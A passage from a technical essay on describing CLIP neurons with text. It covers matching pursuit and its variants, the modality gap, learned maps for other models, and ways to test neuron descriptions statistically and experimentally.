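It is also unclear how much of the accuracy with 128 texts comes from their meaning. In a space of 512 dimensions, any 512 independent vectors can reproduce every direction exactly, and the algorithm can choose the most useful 128 from tens of thousands. By a rough estimate, the same search over 30,000 random vectors would recover well over 90 per cent of a direction's squared length with 128 of them, and about 13 per cent with four. So nearly full accuracy with 128 texts is weak evidence that the words describe the direction well. The results with few texts are more informative, but they need a comparison with random vectors, which Gandelsman and colleagues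 don't report for neurons.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues compared image descriptions with common words and random vectors for attention heads. The descriptions gave higher accuracy at every set size tested, from 10 to 60 texts per head. This suggests that descriptions have some real advantage, at least for heads.

Bu and Gandelsman applied matching pursuit to the neuron-head pairs of a ResNet, using the 30,000 common words. With 64 words per pair, this was more accurate than their baseline for whole neurons. But each neuron has 48 pairs, so this amounts to 3,072 words per neuron.

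Anyone publishing a four-word description should run the algorithm with $m = 4$ and report the cosine between the four-word sum and the direction. The top four texts of a 128-text decomposition aren't necessarily the best four on their own, because the later texts change all the weights.

### Reading the published lists

The table shows examples from layer 9 of ViT-B-32, with the signs of the weights. Each row gives shortened versions of some of the top four descriptions.

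| Neuron | Top four common words | Some of the top image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | + snowy, + frost, + closings, + advent | + falling snowflakes, + extreme weather, − bucket in a construction site |
| 2914 | + motorhome, + yacht, + cirrus, + cabriolet | + stretch limousine, + pinstriped suit, + Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 974 | + runners, + races, − dolphin, + expiration | − race, − running dog, + hammerhead shark |
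| 2002 | − genres, + governance, + gravel, + conserve | + sustainable living, + train yard, − snow-covered rooftops |

Neuron 4 is the easiest to interpret. Both lists are mainly about snow and winter, and "closings" may refer to school closings in bad weather. Neuron 2914 combines boats with several kinds of car. "Cirrus" may refer to the aircraft maker or the Chrysler car rather than the cloud.

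For neuron 974, one list has positive weights for "runners" and "races", while the other has a negative weight for a photograph of a race. The principal component's sign is arbitrary and probably differed between the two runs. Reversing all the signs in one list makes the two agree, with running at one end of the direction and sea animals at the other. Orienting the direction so that the coefficient $x_n(I)$ is positive on the images where the neuron's effect is largest avoids this problem. If the coefficient is positive on some of those images and negative on others, both ends of the direction need a description.

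Neuron 2002 has no obvious theme. "Conserve" and "sustainable living" are related, and a train yard might contain gravel, but links like these are easy to find between any two short lists. The neuron may mix many concepts, or the pool may lack the right words. Its strongest word also has a negative weight, so that word may be a correction for other words.

Publishing the sizes of the weights would help readers judge the words, because a word with a much larger weight than the rest probably fits, while top words with about equal weights may be close to arbitrary. Bu and Gandelsman publish them for some ResNet neurons and neuron-head pairs. For the pair of neuron 2384 and head 35, "routers" has a weight of 2.10, and the next two words have weights of −0.99 and −0.94. For neuron 2384 as a whole, the top words are "kobe" at 1.00, "alfa" at −0.98 and "redmond" at 0.91, although its top images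 show routers.

### The modality gap

Some of the odd negative words may come from the way CLIP arranges its embeddings. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) compared photographs and captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned pictures. Two images typically had a clearly positive cosine, as did two captions, but the cosine between an image and a caption was usually closer to zero. Images and texts therefore occupy different regions of their shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

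It affects a decomposition because all text vectors have a large part in common. We can represent this shared part by adding a third dimension to the yacht example. The neuron's direction is then (0.8, 0.6, 0), "yacht" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "car" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A third word, "genres", has nothing to do with boats or cars and is (0, 0, 1).

The algorithm first picks "yacht", with a dot product of 0.48. This adds some of the shared part, which the direction doesn't contain, and leaves a residual of (0.512, 0.6, −0.384). The residual's dot product is 0.053 with "car" and −0.384 with "genres", so "genres" comes second. Once the algorithm has added "car" as well, the description is

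$$1.33\ \text{yacht}\;+\;1.00\ \text{car}\;-\;1.87\ \text{genres}$$

The match is exact, but the word with the largest weight, "genres", has a dot product of zero with the direction. It serves only to cancel what "yacht" and "car" have in common because both are texts.

The usual correction subtracts the average text vector from every text's vector and rescales the results to length 1. If the average over a large pool is (0, 0, 0.8), "yacht" becomes (1, 0, 0) and "car" becomes (0, 1, 0). The algorithm then returns 0.8 "yacht" plus 0.6 "car", without using "genres".

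Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average text embedding from each text embedding and the average image embedding from each image embedding. Without this step, their results were worse on all three of their measures: classification accuracy, similarity to the original embedding, and agreement with captions written by people. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe such a correction for neurons. The word "genres" in the list for neuron 2002 could be an artefact that this correction would remove, but we can't tell from the list alone.

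Centring the texts is probably enough for a neuron direction. The direction describes how a neuron's effects differ from their average, so it shouldn't contain the average image. *From Weights to Concepts* subtracts the average image from directions that come from a head's weights. Those directions aren't image embeddings either, so it is less clear that the subtraction helps.

### Allowing only positive weights

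SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, describes whole image embeddings instead of single neurons, and it allows no negative weights. It finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad w\ge 0$$

Here $z$ is the centred image embedding, and the columns of $C$ are the centred vectors of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from web captions. The second term penalizes the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In most of the experiments, between 5 and 20 concepts remain. SpLiCE fits all the weights together, so its result doesn't depend on an early pick, unlike that of matching pursuit, but it still depends on the pool.

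Bhalla and colleagues argue that negative concepts often have no clear meaning. "Day" has an opposite, but "tiger" has no obvious one. They also found that even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. When they allowed negative weights, the match to the embedding improved slightly, but the words agreed less with people's captions because the negatively weighted words often named things that weren't in the picture.

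This argument is weaker for neurons because a neuron's direction describes a change to the embedding rather than the contents of a picture, and that change can make the embedding less similar to a concept. Positive weights alone describe only one end of the direction, which is the wrong end if the principal component has the wrong sign. One solution is to decompose both $r_n$ and $-r_n$ with positive weights and check which end the neuron's strongest images are on.

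All of these methods assume that CLIP represents a mixture of concepts roughly as a sum. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and comparing the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average. But the cosine between the sum and the real embedding was only 0.76, so addition is a fairly rough approximation. For pairs of joined captions, the cosine was 0.88.

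They also compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors and found that the words gave much better classification accuracy but often came no closer to the original embedding. They suggest that CLIP's embeddings also contain information without a clear meaning, which words can't express. Another reason may be that CLIP classifies pictures by comparing them with text vectors, so a sum of text vectors can preserve what matters for classification while missing much of the rest. Gandelsman and colleagues also judged their descriptions of neurons by classification accuracy, so those descriptions may miss part of a neuron's direction too.

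### Preferring words that fit together

Matching pursuit often returns words that seem unrelated. *From Weights to Concepts* introduces a variant called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which allows only positive weights and favours texts that resemble those it has already picked. If $\rho$ is the residual and $S$ is the set of texts picked so far, the score of a new text $t$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t)=\langle \rho,t\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle t,s\rangle$$

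The first term is the score in ordinary matching pursuit, and the second is a chosen constant $\lambda$ times the average similarity to the texts in $S$.

The study compared COMP with the nearest texts and with ordinary matching pursuit restricted to positive weights. It measured fidelity as the cosine between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the texts. To measure interpretability, it had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the texts fit together.

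| Method | Fidelity | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest texts | Low, and more texts help little | High |
| Positive matching pursuit | High | Low |
| COMP | Close to the original directions | High enough to give the best balance |

No method matched all the directions perfectly, even with 50 texts.

COMP, which the study developed for directions inside attention heads, is riskier for neurons that mix concepts. In the two-dimensional yacht example, after COMP has picked "ship", the score is 0.338 + 0.28λ for "car" and −0.099 + 0.96λ for "yacht". With λ = 0.3, a value the study uses, COMP still picks "car", which scores 0.42 against 0.19 for "yacht". If λ is above about 0.64, it picks "yacht" instead. The refit then gives "yacht" a weight of zero, because a positive weight would make the match worse, and the two-text description leaves out "car".

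In a real space of hundreds of dimensions, a text's dot product with the residual is often smaller than in this example, so a smaller λ could have the same effect. The interpretability score has a similar bias. "Yacht" and "cabriolet" would probably score lower than "yacht" and "ship", even if the neuron pushes toward both boats and cars.

Running both algorithms on a neuron therefore makes sense. If COMP matches the direction nearly as well as ordinary matching pursuit, its list is easier to read. If COMP does much worse, the neuron may well have more than one meaning.

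### Why attention heads need a different search

For attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan. A head's output varies in many directions, so TextSpan looks for a set of texts that account for as much of the variation across images as possible, rather than matching one vector. In each round, it computes the dot product of every text with the head's output on every image, and picks the text whose dot products vary most. It then removes that text's direction from all the outputs and all the remaining texts, so the next text accounts for variation that the earlier ones didn't.

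TextSpan doesn't work for a neuron that we have already reduced to one direction. It first projects the texts onto the space of the outputs, which for this neuron is a single line. The text with the largest dot product then explains all the variation and leaves nothing for a second round, so TextSpan would return only the nearest text, with the problems described above. It could still be useful for a neuron's full second-order effects, which vary in up to 24 dimensions for layer 9.

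TextSpan's pool of 3,498 sentences also shows how much the choice of sentences can shape the result. Gandelsman and colleagues started with general image descriptions from ChatGPT, then asked for more sentences that fit the patterns they found, such as more about colours. This made it easier to describe heads that deal with colours, but not heads whose role nobody had noticed. One explanation they suggest for the heads without a clear role is that the pool lacked the right descriptions.

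### Telling a description from noise

A search over 30,000 words always returns some words, even for a meaningless direction, and people easily find themes in short lists. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that noise can produce components that look interpretable, and they develop a statistical test for whether a set of embeddings has any structure to describe.

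Pure noise looks the same from every direction, whereas real concepts should make some directions stand out. To test for such directions, Zhao and colleagues first reduce the embeddings to their main components. They then rotate each image's values at random, independently of the other images, which keeps the values' overall size but destroys any preferred directions. They repeat this many times to learn what to expect from noise, and compare the real data with the rotated data on two measures of how unevenly the values are spread.

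Embeddings of ImageNet pictures differed clearly from the rotated versions. For 10,000 images of random pixels, the test found no significant structure (p = 0.62 and 0.81). So CLIP's embeddings of real pictures contain directions worth describing. But the test applies to a whole set of embeddings, so it can't show whether "governance" and "gravel" are the right words for one neuron.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable if no combination of a fixed vocabulary's vectors can reproduce the true concepts, and that this error grows with the mismatch. With a large pool, such as 30,000 words, unrestricted combinations can almost certainly reproduce any direction, so the theorem's lower limit on the error is zero. In practice, the limit comes from using only a few words or only positive weights.

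A similar comparison with noise would work for single neurons. One could decompose a few thousand random directions with the same pool and number of texts, and record how closely each sum matches its direction. If a neuron's four words fit no better than those for a typical random direction, the list means little.

A list that closely matches a neuron's direction may still be unstable, because it can depend on a few accidental choices. One could test this by repeating the decomposition with random halves of the pool, and with directions computed from different sets of images. The comparison should cover themes as well as exact words, because replacing "ship" with "yacht" matters much less than losing "car". Gandelsman and colleagues report neither test, but the lists from their two pools can be compared informally. Snow appears in both lists for neuron 4 and camping in both for neuron 600,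 but the two lists for neuron 2002 have little in common.

### Models without a text encoder

Many vision models have no text encoder, so their internal vectors can't be compared with words directly. Researchers can instead train a map from the model's vectors into CLIP's space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi did this for vision transformers in 2024 by splitting the final output into the contributions of components such as attention heads and learning a linear map for each component.

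*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to smaller units and other kinds of model. Its neurons are single entries of a layer's output vector, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues study hidden MLP units. The method keeps CLIP fixed and uses 100,000 ImageNet images to train one linear map from the layer's activations into CLIP's space. The map is trained to bring the activations close to both CLIP's embedding of the same image and CLIP's embedding of the label that the model predicts.

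Once the map is trained, researchers can activate a single neuron, set all the others to zero, pass this through the map, and compare the output with the vectors of words. Because the map is linear, each neuron has a fixed direction in CLIP's space, much like the direction of a neuron in CLIP itself.

However, a neuron's second-order effect in CLIP comes from the model's own weights and activations, while the directions in a learned map reflect which activations tend to occur with which images and labels in the training data. If a neuron responds to anything white, and most white training pictures show snow, the map may link the neuron to "snow", even though the model uses it for white things in general. When neurons are usually active together, the map can also split the credit between them in a way that has little to do with how the model uses them.

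Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of training data and goals matters. They used the map to find the five neurons most closely linked to each concept, doubled those neurons' activations, and measured the change in accuracy. For ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, a map trained only on predicted labels raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, slightly more than the full method's 5.3.

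They then tried textures that weren't in the training data, with CLIP as the model. When the map was trained only on predicted labels, doubling the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, but this varied by about 2.5 points between runs. The full method raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and a map trained only on images raised it by 0.7. A map that learns mainly from a model's labels may therefore fit those labels well but work poorly for other concepts.

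Learned maps also carry over CLIP's weaknesses. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are limited by CLIP's coverage of concepts and may be affected by its biases. If CLIP places two kinds of tissue in medical scans close together, the map will probably give both the same description, even if the model under study distinguishes them.

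## Testing whether a description is right

The list "snowy, frost, closings, advent" could be wrong about neuron 4's output, if the neuron doesn't push image embeddings toward snow, or about its input, if the neuron has little effect on pictures of snow. The words come from the neuron's direction, so strictly they describe only the output, but most readers will take them to describe the pictures the neuron affects too.

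Researchers have tested descriptions of CLIP's neurons by looking at pictures, predicting CLIP's mistakes, using the neurons for practical tasks, and comparing the descriptions with controls. Looking at pictures is the weakest test, and a controlled comparison is the strongest. Success in a practical task is harder to rank because some of the tasks don't use the descriptions.

### Looking at the strongest images

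The quickest test is to rank pictures by the length of a neuron's second-order effect and compare the top ones with the words in the neuron's description. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with about 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. For the neurons they show, the words match the objects in the top ten pictures, including cases where one neuron has large effects on both boats and cars.

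The top 50 pictures show further concepts that the four published texts don't cover. If a neuron matters for about 2 per cent of images, it strongly affects about 100 of these 5,000, so the top ten are only a tenth of the images a description should cover. The missing concepts may be among the other 124 texts in the neuron's decomposition, which would be easy to check. There are also only about five pictures per class, so a neuron that responded to a single class would run out of matching pictures long before rank 50.

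Even a perfect match at rank 50 would leave the description partly untested, because the test ignores the pictures on which the neuron has little effect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. Three measures use the count of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label. Recall divides this count by the number that activate the neuron, precision by the number that fit the label, and intersection over union (IoU) by the number that do at least one.

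| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking a label against the pictures that activate a neuron most measures only recall, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". The label "vehicle" would likewise pass this test for a CLIP neuron that responds only to yachts and convertibles.

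### Predicting CLIP's mistakes

A description is more convincing if it predicts something nobody has looked at yet. Gandelsman and colleagues used their word lists to predict which objects would make CLIP misclassify a picture. If the neurons that push toward "dog" also have "elephant" in their lists, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP choose "dog". This works only if elephants activate those neurons and the neurons push the embedding toward "dog", so the experiment tests the input and the output together.

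The paper's symbols for the two classes change places partway through its text, so it is safer to name their roles. The shown class is what the picture contains, and the wrong class is what CLIP should mistake it for. The procedure for ViT-B-32 has six steps:

1. Subtract the caption vector of the shown class from that of the wrong class. Call the result $v$.
2. Among the 9,216 neurons in layers 8 to 10, find the 100 whose directions have the largest dot product with $v$, ignoring its sign.
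3. Score each of the 30,000 common words by the weight it has in these neurons' decompositions.
4. Remove synonyms of the wrong class and give the 25 best words to the language model Llama 3. Ask it for 50 short picture descriptions that name the shown class, use as many of the words as possible and leave out the wrong class.
5. Pick ten of these descriptions at random and have the image generator DeepFloyd IF make ten pictures from each.
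6. Remove by hand any picture that lacks the shown class or contains the wrong one, then let CLIP choose between the two captions.

The score of word $j$ in the third step is

$$w_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_j^{\,n}\,\langle v,\,r_n\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the 100 neurons and $\gamma_j^{\,n}$ is the word's weight in the decomposition of neuron $n$. A neuron whose direction has a dot product of 0.2 with $v$ and whose decomposition gives "elephant" a weight of 1.5 adds 0.3 to the score of "elephant". Reversing the neuron's direction would change the sign of both numbers and leave their product the same, so the arbitrary sign of a principal component does no harm here.

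Gandelsman and colleagues compared the method with three baselines. One uses 100 random neurons, and another uses directions computed from the neurons' ablation effects. The third takes the words whose vectors are most similar to $v$, without using neurons. The classes come from CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

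| Shown class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Ablation effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 3.3 (0.9) | 6.3 (4.8) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 5.0 (2.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (1.9) |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 2.8 (3.7) | 1.0 (1.4) |

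### How much the mistakes prove

The second-order effects gave the highest average in all five tasks. If the four methods were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000. The gap is clear for dog to deer and for ship to truck. In the other three tasks, the results varied too much across the three runs to show how large the gap is. CIFAR-10 allows 90 such tasks, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose these five.

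Between 77 and 95 of every 100 pictures failed to fool CLIP. This isn't necessarily evidence against the descriptions, because other parts of the procedure can fail too. The language model may write an incoherent sentence, or the image generator may leave out the object that was supposed to cause the mistake. Pictures removed by hand also seem to count as failures, since the rates are out of 100 generated pictures.

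Pictures that contain both a ship and a truck have to be removed by hand, because they would not show a mistake. But someone has to decide whether a blurry shape behind the ship is a truck, and that decision could favour one method. The paper doesn't report whether the people sorting the pictures knew which method had produced each one. With success rates of 5 to 8 per cent, a handful of doubtful pictures would affect the comparison.

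The classifier also chose between only two captions. Suppose a cluttered picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.24 with "dog", 0.25 with "deer" and 0.28 with "horse". The picture counts as a success in the two-class test between "dog" and "deer", but with all ten classes CLIP would answer "horse". The rates therefore probably overstate how often these pictures would cause the predicted mistake in ordinary use.

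It is also unclear how much the neurons contribute to finding the right words. Adding up the word vectors with their scores gives

$$\sum_j w_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)=\sum_n \langle v,r_n\rangle\,\hat r_n$$

The right-hand side is roughly the part of $v$ that the chosen neurons can express, so the best words are close to a sparse decomposition of $v$ itself. The similar-words baseline takes only the nearest words, which often repeat one meaning, so the new method may do better partly because it turns vectors into words better. Running matching pursuit directly on $v$, without any neurons, would test this. The ablation-effect baseline is some evidence against this explanation, since it also decomposes neuron directions and still did much worse.

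Heatmaps of some pictures that fooled CLIP show that the added objects contribute most to the wrong answer, which supports the claim that the objects cause the mistakes. The heatmaps don't show that the objects act through the 100 chosen neurons. One could test this by computing those neurons' second-order effects on the pictures that fooled CLIP and checking whether they point toward the wrong class. Even then, the result would cover the 100 neurons and 25 words together, so many of the individual descriptions could still be poor.

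### Finding concepts in a picture

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the word lists to describe single pictures. For each example picture, they took the neurons in layer 9 that were strongly active, which numbered between 29 and 59. They multiplied each word's weight in a neuron's decomposition by the length of that neuron's effect, and added up the results for each word. The ten highest-scoring words were related to the objects in the pictures and their settings.

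The top word for each picture came from only one or two neurons. We should expect roughly this if each neuron has its own 128 words from a pool of 30,000, since 44 neurons then supply about 5,600 entries, or one for every five words in the pool. The active neurons therefore mostly don't support the same words, and a single neuron with a large weight can determine the top word.

If a neuron's direction has the wrong sign, its words count the wrong way here. Multiplying by the signed coefficient $x_n(I)$ instead of the length would fix this. The paper gives only examples for this application and no success rate, and it notes that decomposing the whole image embedding is a more direct way to find concepts.

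### Outlining objects

Neurons are well suited to segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object, because each neuron has a separate activation at every patch. To outline a dog, Gandelsman and colleagues pick the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest dot product with the text vector for "dog", again ignoring its sign. They average these neurons' activations at each patch, rescale the result to the range 0 to 1, and count everything above 0.5 as dog.

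The test uses ImageNet-Segmentation, which marks the main object in each picture. The table gives pixel accuracy, mean intersection over union (mIoU), and mean average precision (mAP). mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. mAP measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels across all thresholds.

| What the map uses | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
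|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| Direct effects of attention heads | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Raw attention weights | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |

The neurons do slightly better than the head-based method from 2023 on all three measures. In the examples, the neurons' maps also cover more of the object, while the head-based maps highlight a few distinctive parts.

These results are good evidence that the neuron directions are useful, but they don't test the descriptions. The method compares each direction with the class name and never uses the neuron's word list, so it would work just as well if every list were nonsense. The results may not depend much on the class either, because each picture has one main object and a map of whatever stands out would score well. Averaging 200 random neurons, or 200 neurons chosen for a different class, would show how much the choice of neurons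 matters.

PASCAL Context is harder because the model has to assign the pixels of a whole scene to many classes. Bu and Gandelsman tested neuron-head pairs on it using the ResNet model RN50x16. For each class, they chose the pairs whose directions are closest to the class name. For each pair, they multiplied the neuron's activation map by a map of how well each patch's contribution through that head matches the class name, then added up the products.

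| Method | Image encoder | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP, an earlier method | RN50x16 | 22.8 |
| Neuron maps alone | RN50x16 | 16.5 |
| Head maps alone | RN50x16 | 24.7 |
| 100 best pairs | RN50x16 | 20.0 |
| 20,000 best pairs | RN50x16 | 26.2 |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B-16 | 40.1 |

The pairs score 3.4 points higher than MaskCLIP but far lower than SC-CLIP, which uses a vision transformer. SC-CLIP relies on modified attention, and a similar modification scored only 22.2 on the ResNet. The ResNet also produces a coarser grid of positions, so the encoder probably accounts for much of the difference.

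Using 20,000 pairs gave a map 6.2 points better than using the best 100. Those 20,000 are nearly 14 per cent of all the pairs, or more than six for every neuron in the layer. If a few pairs carried each class, adding thousands of weakly related ones should have made the map worse. Bu and Gandelsman expected it to, because the similarity to the class name drops sharply down the ranking.

With so many pairs, much of the class information may come from the head maps, which already compare every patch with the class name. Head maps alone reach 24.7, so the neurons add at most 1.5 points. A run with 20,000 random pairs would test whether choosing the pairs by their direction helps.

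### Tracking a dataset

Bu and Gandelsman also used pairs to track how a collection of pictures changes over time, and they needed very few. They used Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of cars from different model years. For a word such as "yellow", they took the five pairs whose directions were closest to it. They divided the length of those pairs' contribution by the length of the whole embedding and compared the result with the true share of yellow cars in each year.

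The two followed similar trends. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These are point-biserial correlations, which relate a yes-or-no label to a number, so they probably compare individual photographs within each year. The method takes little compute, even for large collections, because it runs the model only once per picture.

Recognising that a picture contains something yellow may need fewer pairs than finding its edges. However, two concepts are a small sample, and the study doesn't compare the five pairs with the obvious alternative, the cosine between the whole image embedding and the word "yellow". If that works equally well, the pairs are accurate but unnecessary. The five pairs closest to "red" would make a good control, since they shouldn't follow the number of yellow cars.

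### When input labels and output labels disagree

Most methods label a neuron by how it responds to inputs. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a well-known example, works on any vision network because it uses CLIP only to compare pictures with words. It computes the dot product of each picture's CLIP embedding with each word's, then records the neuron's activation on each picture, averaged over positions. It labels the neuron with the word whose dot products across the pictures best match those activations.

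Suppose the input method labels a neuron "snow", while the neuron's second-order effect points toward "sled". Both labels could be right if the neuron responds to snow and makes the embedding more like "sled", perhaps because the two often appeared together in training. Or the neuron may be active on both snow and sleds, but later attention heads pass on its output only where there is a sled. The labels would then differ because the input method averages over all positions equally, whereas the second-order effect weights them by attention.

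Pictures of snow without a sled can distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the neuron still adds "sled" to the embedding. If the second is right, the neuron is active but adds very little. If it does neither, at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

Such disagreements can be common in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) labels neurons and learned directions in two ways, by the texts that activate them and by the words they promote, and compares the results. One unit was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases like "trade war", which neither would suggest alone.

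Each label went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit if the label was right and five that should not. The label passed if the first five gave a higher average activation than the other five. For neurons in Llama 3.1, labels based on the texts that activate a neuron passed 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for labels based on the words it promotes.

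In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote. A judge then had to pick the resulting texts out of three sets, two of which came from amplifying random units, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of learned directions in the model Gemma 2, the order was reversed, with labels based on promoted words passing 56.5 per cent of the time and labels based on activating texts passing 49.2 per cent. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests.

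The researchers then compared the input and output labels of 100 units whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 units. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Disagreement between the two labels is therefore weak evidence that one is wrong, and a neuron may need two labels.

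A neuron can reduce the signal that activates it. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared the direction that activates each neuron with the vector the neuron adds. In three training runs of a language model with 405 million parameters, the two pointed more than 90 degrees apart for 83.2 per cent of neurons, compared with half before training. If CLIP has such neurons, one labelled "snow" because snow activates it could reduce the snow signal in the residual stream. Later attention heads could still change the direction of its output, so only the second-order effect or a similar measure would show what reaches the embedding.

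### Scoring a label on every picture

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng clarified what makes a good score for labels based on the input by putting 18 measures, many of them in common use, through two checks. The first check takes the correct label for a neuron and removes it from half of the pictures it applies to. The second adds the label to random pictures until twice as many carry it. Both changes make the label worse, so a useful measure should give it a lower score.

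Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score (which combines precision and recall), IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 pictures out of 5,000 that show a sled. If we wrongly add the label "sled" to 10 other pictures, the share of correctly labelled pictures falls only from 100 to 99.8 per cent, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters for CLIP because each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

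Tests with generated pictures have a related weakness. They label a picture as containing a sled only if the prompt asked for one, so they miss sleds that appear in other pictures. Measures that tolerate these missing labels tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow. The experiment with misclassified pictures can't detect that a description is too narrow either, because a neuron that responds to elephants and twenty other things would still help to make CLIP mistake a cat for a dog.

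In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used correlation, one of the five measures, with human judges. Testing one label for one neuron would cost about $600 if people judged every picture. They cut this to $0.72 by showing the judges mainly the most informative pictures, correcting for the uneven selection, and combining the judges' answers with a model's estimates. The study covered five labelling methods and 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers.

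The average correlations between the labels and the neurons' activations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. CLIP-Dissect came second overall, with 0.16. A correlation of 0.24 means that even the best one-concept labels explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Mistakes by the judges, who were wrong about 13 per cent of the time in a pilot test, lower these figures somewhat. In an automatic version of the test, allowing about four concepts per neuron instead of one raised one method's correlation from 0.18 to 0.29, as we would expect if many neurons are polysemantic.

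Both studies exclude descriptions of a neuron's output, such as those from second-order effects, and note that these may need different methods. Neither study reports comparable scores for the word lists of CLIP's neurons. But the recommendation to test a description on pictures that were not used to create it still applies directly.

### Changing the neurons

Shi and colleagues tested labels by changing the neurons, which checks whether the model uses them as the labels suggest. For each ImageNet class, they took the five neurons that their learned map links most closely to the class and either doubled them or set them to zero. They repeated both changes with neurons chosen by other methods. Doubling should make the class easier for CLIP to recognise, and zeroing should make it harder. The table shows the change in CLIP's accuracy in percentage points.

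| How the five neurons were chosen | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation on the class | −8.05 | −23.30 |
| Network Dissection | +0.23 | −0.88 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | −0.04 | −1.16 |
| Learned map of Shi and colleagues | +1.10 | −1.50 |

Zeroing the most active neurons lowered accuracy by far the most, but doubling them also lowered it, so CLIP probably depends on them for something more general than the class. Zeroing alone would have suggested that they represent the class. The learned map gave the expected results for both zeroing and doubling, as did Network Dissection, an older method that compares activation maps with hand-labelled image regions, though the effects were small for both methods. Including five random neurons would make the comparison easier to judge.

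The same study also used neurons whose meaning is certain, in the last layer of ordinary classifiers, where each neuron is the score for one class. *CLIP-Dissect* found the exact class name for 95.6 per cent of these neurons in a ResNet-50, and the learned map found it for all of them. The perfect score is weaker evidence for the map because the map learned from the model's predicted labels, which are what these neurons produce. Neurons in the last layer may also be much easier to label than those in the middle.

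An accurate description of a second-order effect can fail this kind of test, because later layers may compensate for the change.

### A short protocol

A fair test of second-order descriptions needs little beyond the code that produced them:

1. **Hold out images.** Compute the neuron's direction and words on one set of pictures and test them on another. Add a set from a different source if possible. An earlier study of the language model BERT found neurons that seemed to have one meaning on one dataset and a quite different meaning on another.
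2. **State a prediction in advance.** It should name the claim, the measure and the result that would count as failure. For the input, it might be that neuron 4's coefficient will have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the presence of snow. For the output, it might be that on the held-out pictures with the longest effects, the neuron will raise the similarity to its own words more than to 95 per cent of other neurons' lists.
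3. **Compare with random directions.** Treat a few hundred random directions in the joint space as if they were neurons, using the image embedding's dot product with each direction as its coefficient. Describe them from the same text pool with the same number of words, and score them in the same way. Their scores won't be zero, because a picture of snow tends to have a higher dot product with any direction that lies near "snow".
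4. **Shuffle the labels.** Give each neuron the description of another neuron from the same layer and score it again. If the real assignment beats all of 999 random ones, the p-value is 0.001.
5. **Report every neuron tested.** Choose the neurons at random before looking at their words, and publish the failures along with the successes.

The two controls catch different errors. A description that scores no better than descriptions of random directions may reflect only the structure of CLIP's space. One that scores better than those but almost as well on other neurons is probably too general, as "animal" would be in a layer where hundreds of neurons respond to animals.

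## What the second-order effect does not count

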